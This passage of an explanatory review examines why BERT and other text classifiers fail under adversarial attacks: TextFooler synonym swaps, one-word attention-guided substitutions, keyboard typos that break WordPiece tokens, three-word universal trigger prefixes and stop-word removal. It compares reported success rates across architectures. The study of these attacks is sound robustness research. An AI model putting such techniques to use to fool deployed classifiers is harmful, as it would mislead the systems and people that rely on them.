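| IMDb | 89.2 → 0.0 (3.5) | 89.8 → 0.3 (5.1) | 90.9 → 13.6 (6.1) |
| Yelp | 93.8 → 1.1 (8.3) | 96.0 → 2.1 (10.6) | 97.0 → 6.6 (13.9) |
| AG's News | 91.5 → 1.5 (15.2) | 91.3 → 3.8 (18.6) | 94.2 → 12.5 (22.0) |
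| Fake news | 96.7 → 15.9 (11.0) | 94.0 → 16.4 (10.1) | 97.8 → 19.3 (11.7) |

BERT kept more accuracy than either of the other two models on all five datasets, and TextFooler had to change more words to fool it. IMDb gives the fairest comparison, because the three models' accuracies were within two points of each other before the attack.

BERT's advantage disappears on SNLI, the natural language inference set. TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy to 4.0%, compared with 3.5% for InferSent, which encodes each sentence with an LSTM, and 5.1% for ESIM, which also uses attention to match words across the two sentences. The attack changed about 18% of the words for each model.

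This kind of brittleness therefore doesn't require self-attention, which counts against the separate-source version of the attention explanation. But comparing architectures can't show why BERT itself fails. A CNN keeps only each filter's strongest response, so one word can dominate its prediction, while BERT could be just as fragile because of its attention.

The models also fail on different texts. When Jin and colleagues gave the other two networks the IMDb reviews that had fooled BERT, the CNN labelled 84.1% correctly and the LSTM 85.1%. On SNLI, InferSent labelled 58.2% of BERT's failures correctly and ESIM 54.6%. If all the models had learned the same misleading words from the data, more of these texts should have fooled them all. However, TextFooler stops as soon as the label flips, so many of its texts only just fool their target. Shen and colleagues found that most such texts also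 failed to fool a second model of the same type.

### One changed word in recurrent and self-attentive models

In *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models*, Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019) compared three models: ordinary BERT, a three-layer BERT without pretraining, and an LSTM with a single attention layer on top. They included the second model to account for the effect of pretraining. They attacked the models on 100 Yelp reviews that all three classified correctly, and each attack could change only one word. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

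| How the attack chose the word | LSTM | BERT | BERT without pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, one try | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Any word with a listed synonym | 27 | 6 | 15 |
| Least attention | 16 | 11 | 32 |
| Most attention | 62 | 17 | 35 |
| Largest effect on the output | 79 | 52 | 53 |

Under the strongest attack, BERT without pretraining did about as well as pretrained BERT and much better than the LSTM, although its clean accuracy was lower than the LSTM's (87.3% against 90.7%). So pretraining can't be the whole reason for BERT's advantage. Hsieh and colleagues say that self-attentive models were consistently harder to attack, but one attack, replacing the least-attended word, fooled BERT without pretraining twice as often as it fooled the LSTM.

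The two attention-based attacks also test whether BERT is most vulnerable at the words it attends to most. Replacing the most-attended word flipped 62% of the LSTM's labels but only 17% of BERT's. BERT's figure was below 10% when Hsieh and colleagues used attention from its last layer instead of its first. These results suggest that BERT relies less on a single heavily weighted word than the LSTM does. But the attacks averaged attention across all 12 heads, so they could have missed a word that only one head weighted heavily.

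In one example, BERT's prediction switched from positive to negative when an attack changed "I truly enjoyed my visit here" to "I truly jammed my visit here". The average attention on the changed word rose from 0.126 to 0.133, and no other word's share changed by more than 0.01. The switch seems to come from the new word's content rather than a shift in attention, though larger shifts in single heads could have cancelled out in the average, and shifts in other layers could have gone unseen. The LSTM failed on the same sentence when "cello" replaced "my", and its attention on "enjoyed" fell from 0.528 to 0.309.

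Hsieh and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why self-attention might be stable. When the changed word's vector moves by Δx, the attention score that each token gives this word also changes. Suppose the token vectors are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, and Δx is no longer than δ. The expected size of the change in a score is then at most Cδ/√d, where C depends on the size of the query and key matrices. With BERT-base's 768 dimensions, 1/√d is about 0.036, so most tokens' scores should change very little. In a recurrent network, by contrast, every later state depends on the altered one. In Hsieh and colleagues' sentiment experiment, a one-word attack changed the LSTM's vectors by an average of 83% of their length and BERT's by 56%.

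The theorem covers only one layer, and trained token vectors are not evenly scattered. Training aligns some queries with the keys that matter for the label, so the few attention scores that do change could be the important ones.

### Misspellings and broken words

A misspelling changes BERT's input before the model computes any attention weights. BERT's tokenizer, WordPiece, looks up each word in its vocabulary. If the word is missing, WordPiece splits off the longest entry that matches the beginning of the word, then does the same with what remains.

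*Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "a subject like this should inspire reaction in its audience; the pianist does not". If "inspire" is misspelled as "inspird", BERT's tokenizer splits it into "ins", "pi" and "rd". BERT then receives three vectors that it learned from other words instead of the vector for "inspire". The two extra tokens also move "reaction" from position 7 to position 9, counting [CLS] as 0. Since each input vector includes a position vector, the typo also changes the input for every later word.

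Sun and colleagues added keyboard typos to film-review sentences from SST-2. They used gradients to rank the words by influence, then put the typos in the most influential, the least influential or random words. The table shows BERT's accuracy in per cent.

| Number of typos | Most influential words | Random words | Least influential words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| 1 | 69.0 | 86.1 | 91.7 |
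| 2 | 62.3 | 80.6 | 90.4 |
| 5 | 53.6 | 60.8 | 87.2 |
| 10 | 53.0 | 39.3 | 83.9 |

(Elsewhere the paper reports 70.3% for one typo in an influential word.) A single well-placed typo lowered accuracy by over 20 points. The values in the first column then level off because the search keeps choosing words it has already misspelled.

The harm also depended on the kind of typo, which fits the tokenization explanation. Adding a letter did the least harm, because a word such as "applee" can keep most of its original pieces. Hitting a neighbouring key did the most harm, because it can produce rare strings such as "9wn".

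Two classifiers built on recurrent networks with GloVe vectors lost only about 6 points on the sentences with one typo, compared with more than 20 for BERT. But Sun and colleagues had chosen those typos to fool BERT, so the comparison doesn't show that the other classifiers are less brittle. It is also unclear whether the word pieces created by a typo mislead BERT or merely hide an important word. Masking the same words would help to distinguish these explanations, because a mask removes the word without suggesting another.

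Attention still plays a part, because the early layers have to combine "ins", "pi" and "rd" before the model can recognise anything like "inspire", and a model with more training at this might do it better. Two studies of inflections, the endings that mark tense or number, suggest that both the tokenizer and the training data matter. *Mind Your Inflections! Improving NLP for Non-Standard Englishes with Base-Inflection Encoding* (2020) introduced a tokenizer that separates a word's base form from its inflection, so that the base form stays the same when the ending changes. Models that used it were more robust to altered inflections. The paper attributes this to the more stable input, but the tokenizer made original and altered texts only 1% to 2.5% more similar.

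*It's Morphin' Time! Combating Linguistic Discrimination with Inflectional Perturbations* (2020) added four copies of each training example, with altered inflections, to the training data. After one more pass of fine-tuning, the models were significantly more robust. They answered questions or translated text, so the result may not fully apply to classifiers.

Tokenization can explain failures caused by misspellings, changed word endings and rare substitutes that the tokenizer splits, but it can't explain why a prediction changes when one common word is replaced by a common synonym and each is a single token.

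### Synonyms with different vectors

For common synonyms, the trouble may lie in the word vectors and in where fine-tuning draws the boundary between labels. TextFooler accepts a substitute if its vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original's, which allows an angle of about 46 degrees. Suppose a classifier scores each word by the cosine of the angle between its vector and a "positive" direction. A word 60 degrees from that direction scores 0.5, but a synonym 46 degrees further round scores about −0.27. The synonym counts against the positive label, although this classifier has no attention at all. (TextFooler measures similarity with its own set of vectors, so the same words could be closer together or further apart in BERT.)

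Fine-tuning may fail to correct such cases because the labelled data covers only some of the words that a reader would find interchangeable. For a word missing from that data, the classifier depends on where pretraining put the word's vector. This is a hypothesis, and none of the experiments here measured the decision boundary directly.

Retraining on substitutes should then help, but it helped only a little when Jin and colleagues tried it. They expanded BERT's training data with altered texts it had misclassified, retrained it and repeated the attack. Accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on short film reviews and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI. Either the added texts covered too few of the possible substitutes or something else causes most of the failures.

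Earlier training can also change how easily word swaps fool the same architecture. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that A2T, another word-substitution attack, fooled a BERT classifier on 25.4% of texts. This rate was 19.0% when BERT had first been trained on a second dataset and 33.0% when it had first been trained on a third. Under TextFooler, the three versions differed by less than 3 points, and the version most vulnerable to A2T was the least vulnerable. Earlier training changes both BERT's attention and its word vectors, so these results show that training history has an effect but not which part of the model is responsible.

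### Universal adversarial texts

A more direct test keeps the word vectors fixed and changes the network above them. In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts*, Li, Liu and colleagues looked for three words that, when placed in front of almost any text, push a classifier towards a chosen label. They tested CNNs, LSTMs and small networks with one self-attention layer. Each network learned its own word vectors or used frozen ones from GloVe, FastText or BERT. The table gives the percentage of Yelp reviews that received the attacker's label when an established gradient-based search chose the three words.

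| Word vectors | CNN | LSTM | Self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not pretrained | 100 | 55 | 15 |
| GloVe | 91 | 81 | 97 |
| FastText | 100 | 58 | 98 |
| BERT | 24 | 16 | 10 |

With the same self-attention layer, the attack's success rate ranged from 10% to 98% depending on the word vectors. On SST-2, GloVe and FastText also raised it from 43% to 100%. But on AG's News, the self-attention networks resisted the attack whichever vectors they used. These percentages include reviews that a network would have mislabelled without the extra words, so a weak classifier can look more vulnerable than it is.

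The three words also tended to work on other networks that used the same vectors. Li, Liu and colleagues divided the success rate of words borrowed from another network by the success rate of words made for the target network, so a score of 1 means that both worked equally well. On Yelp, words found using an LSTM with GloVe vectors scored 0.73 on the self-attention network with GloVe vectors, and 0 on the self-attention networks with FastText or BERT vectors. Words found using an LSTM with BERT vectors scored 0.70 on the self-attention network with BERT vectors, although they succeeded on no more than 7% of the reviews.

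On SST-2, the pattern was less clear. Words from the GloVe LSTM scored between 0.82 and 1 on the networks with FastText vectors, perhaps because both sets of vectors reflect which words occur together. Li, Liu and colleagues also note that Yuan and colleagues (2021) reached the opposite conclusion for attacks tailored to individual texts, where the architecture mattered more than the vectors.

In the same experiments, reliance on a shortcut didn't require self-attention, as with SPINN's failures on HANS. Li, Liu and colleagues tried the five SST-2 words most strongly associated with a label, and these words had success rates of 10% to 20% on the LSTM, 10% to 50% on the CNN and 0% on the self-attention network.

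Fragile word vectors could explain failures caused by synonyms and inserted words. The evidence from universal texts covers only insertions, and it may not fully apply to fine-tuned BERT because the networks tested kept their pretrained vectors frozen.

### Which components respond to inflection

In *Unpacking Robustness in Inflectional Languages*, Walkowiak, Klonowski and colleagues (2025) studied which parts of a model respond to a changed word ending. They trained XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, to classify Polish and English reviews, then replaced one noun at a time with a synonym. For example, in a Polish sentence about a children's club offering an evening "mini disco", they changed "disco", which has the same form in every grammatical case, to "imprezy" ("parties"), an inflected form of "impreza". They kept only the swaps that changed the model's prediction.

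They then used edge attribution patching, which treats attention heads and feed-forward layers as points in a network and scores the connections between them. Activation patching, described earlier, needs a separate run for every component it tests. As *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) explains, attribution patching instead uses a first-order approximation. For a connection from component u to component v, the score is roughly

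(u′ − u) · ∂F/∂v

Here u and u′ are the first component's outputs for the original and altered texts, and ∂F/∂v is how fast the correct label's probability changes with the input to v. Walkowiak and colleagues averaged this gradient over several points between the two texts, for the same reason Hao and colleagues did in self-attention attribution.

The paper doesn't state how much of the effect comes from attention heads and how much from feed-forward layers. Its diagram of the 50 strongest connections, which overlays the results for inflected and unchanging Polish nouns, contains 16 of the model's 144 heads and all 12 of its feed-forward layers. These counts don't measure each group's share of the effect, because one component can have a much larger effect than another. Five heads in the first layer appeared only for inflected nouns, at every circuit size that Walkowiak and colleagues tried.

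Walkowiak and colleagues also ran the strongest connections alone as smaller circuits, and reported that circuits found with inflected nouns were more robust under four attacks. Most of that advantage comes from the smallest circuits, which had 50 connections. In the larger ones, average accuracy was between 47% and 54% for both kinds of Polish noun, which is about chance with two labels. These larger circuits had mostly stopped working as classifiers, so their scores are weak evidence about robustness.

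The study suggests that the effect of a changed noun passes through attention and feed-forward layers together. It covers synonym swaps and changed endings, with both versions of a text cut to the same number of tokens, so it can't show what happens when a typo splits a word.

### Missing and added function words

Insertions and deletions can also cause errors because they make test texts unlike the training texts. In *On Sensitivity of Deep Learning Based Text Classification Algorithms*, Miyajiwala, Ladkat and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on full texts and tested them on texts without punctuation or stop words. They did not search for harmful edits. The table gives accuracy in per cent on SST-2 and on TREC-6, where the task is to classify questions by the kind of answer they need.

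| Dataset | Training text | Test text | CNN | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Full | Full | 77.4 | 77.9 | 90.9 |
| SST-2 | Full | Reduced | 74.7 | 74.7 | 81.8 |
| SST-2 | Reduced | Reduced | 76.2 | 75.6 | 84.1 |
| TREC-6 | Full | Full | 86.4 | 86.0 | 96.9 |
| TREC-6 | Full | Reduced | 46.4 | 69.2 | 48.8 |
| TREC-6 | Reduced | Reduced | 71.9 | 73.0 | 85.6 |

On SST-2, BERT lost 9 points and the other networks lost about 3. But BERT reached only 84.1% accuracy even when it was trained on reduced texts, so about 7 of the 9 points probably reflect information missing from those texts. Many stop-word lists include "not", and deleting it can reverse the meaning of a review.

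On TREC-6, the mismatch mattered more. BERT's accuracy fell by 48 points, and training on reduced questions recovered 37 of them. The CNN, which has no attention, fell by 40 points, while the LSTM lost only 17. Adding words back to the input of a BERT trained without them raised its accuracy from 84.1% to 86.8% on SST-2 but lowered it from 85.6% to 55.2% on TREC-6. This kind of mismatch helps explain brittleness to bulk insertions and deletions, but explains little about brittleness to replacing one adjective with another.

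### When the new label is right

Swapping a word can change the correct label, as inserting "math" could in the earlier example. Jin and colleagues describe a premise about a kid who is running, which entails "a kid is running" but not "a girl is running".

To check how often this happens, Jin and colleagues asked people to label original and altered texts. The two labels agreed for 92% of the film reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool the LSTM and 85% of the SNLI pairs it had altered to fool BERT. If the model's new label was right whenever the two labels differed, the LSTM's accuracy under attack would be about 9% instead of 3.1%, and BERT's on SNLI would be about 17% instead of 4.0%, both still far below their accuracy on the original texts.

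Invalid examples matter more in Hsieh and colleagues' comparison. A version of their strongest attack that favored words that kept the sentence's overall vector nearly the same fooled the LSTM on 78% of reviews and BERT on 50%. One of its edits turned a "nice treat" into "ostensibly a nice treat", which is fainter praise. People gave the original label to only 52.1% of the texts altered to fool the LSTM, which is about chance, and to 68.8% of those altered to fool BERT.

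If only the flips that people would reject count as errors, the success rates fall to roughly 41% for the LSTM and 34% for BERT. The gap between them shrinks from 28 points to about 6, which is too small to mean much with 100 reviews. People sometimes mislabel unaltered reviews too, so this correction may be too large.

Universal texts have the same weakness. Li, Liu and colleagues filtered out sentiment words, but the words their search found for Yelp still included "Horrible" and "inedible". A favourable review with these words in front could reasonably count as negative.

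A stricter similarity filter can greatly change the measured brittleness. Walkowiak and colleagues accepted an altered text only if a separate model scored its similarity to the original at 0.9 or higher. Under this rule, TextFooler lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy by about 20 points on IMDb and 8 points on AG's News, whereas Jin and colleagues reported drops of 77 and 82 points. The two studies also differed in other ways, including how they ranked words. A strict filter also rejects some harmless edits, so it may hide real errors.

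Invalid examples can inflate the results for synonym swaps, insertions and deletions. The risk is smallest for minor misspellings, which rarely change what a text means to a reader.

### Newer models

Most of these experiments used BERT or older networks, but related models still fail under word substitution. *Precision vs. Perturbation* (2025) attacked three transformer classifiers for Ukrainian texts, using a search that proposed only correctly inflected words. Changing one word lowered accuracy by up to 12.6 points, and changing several lowered it by up to 40.3. GPT-4o, a large language model released in 2024, also scored 6.9 to 15.0 points lower on the altered texts, although the attack targeted the smaller models. Some of the alterations may have changed a text's meaning, which would lower the score of any model that read it correctly.

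A brief search found no word-substitution tests of ModernBERT, a redesigned encoder released in December 2024, though some may exist. ModernBERT differs from BERT in its tokenizer, its pretraining data and the layout of its attention layers, so a difference in robustness between the two would not by itself show which change caused it.
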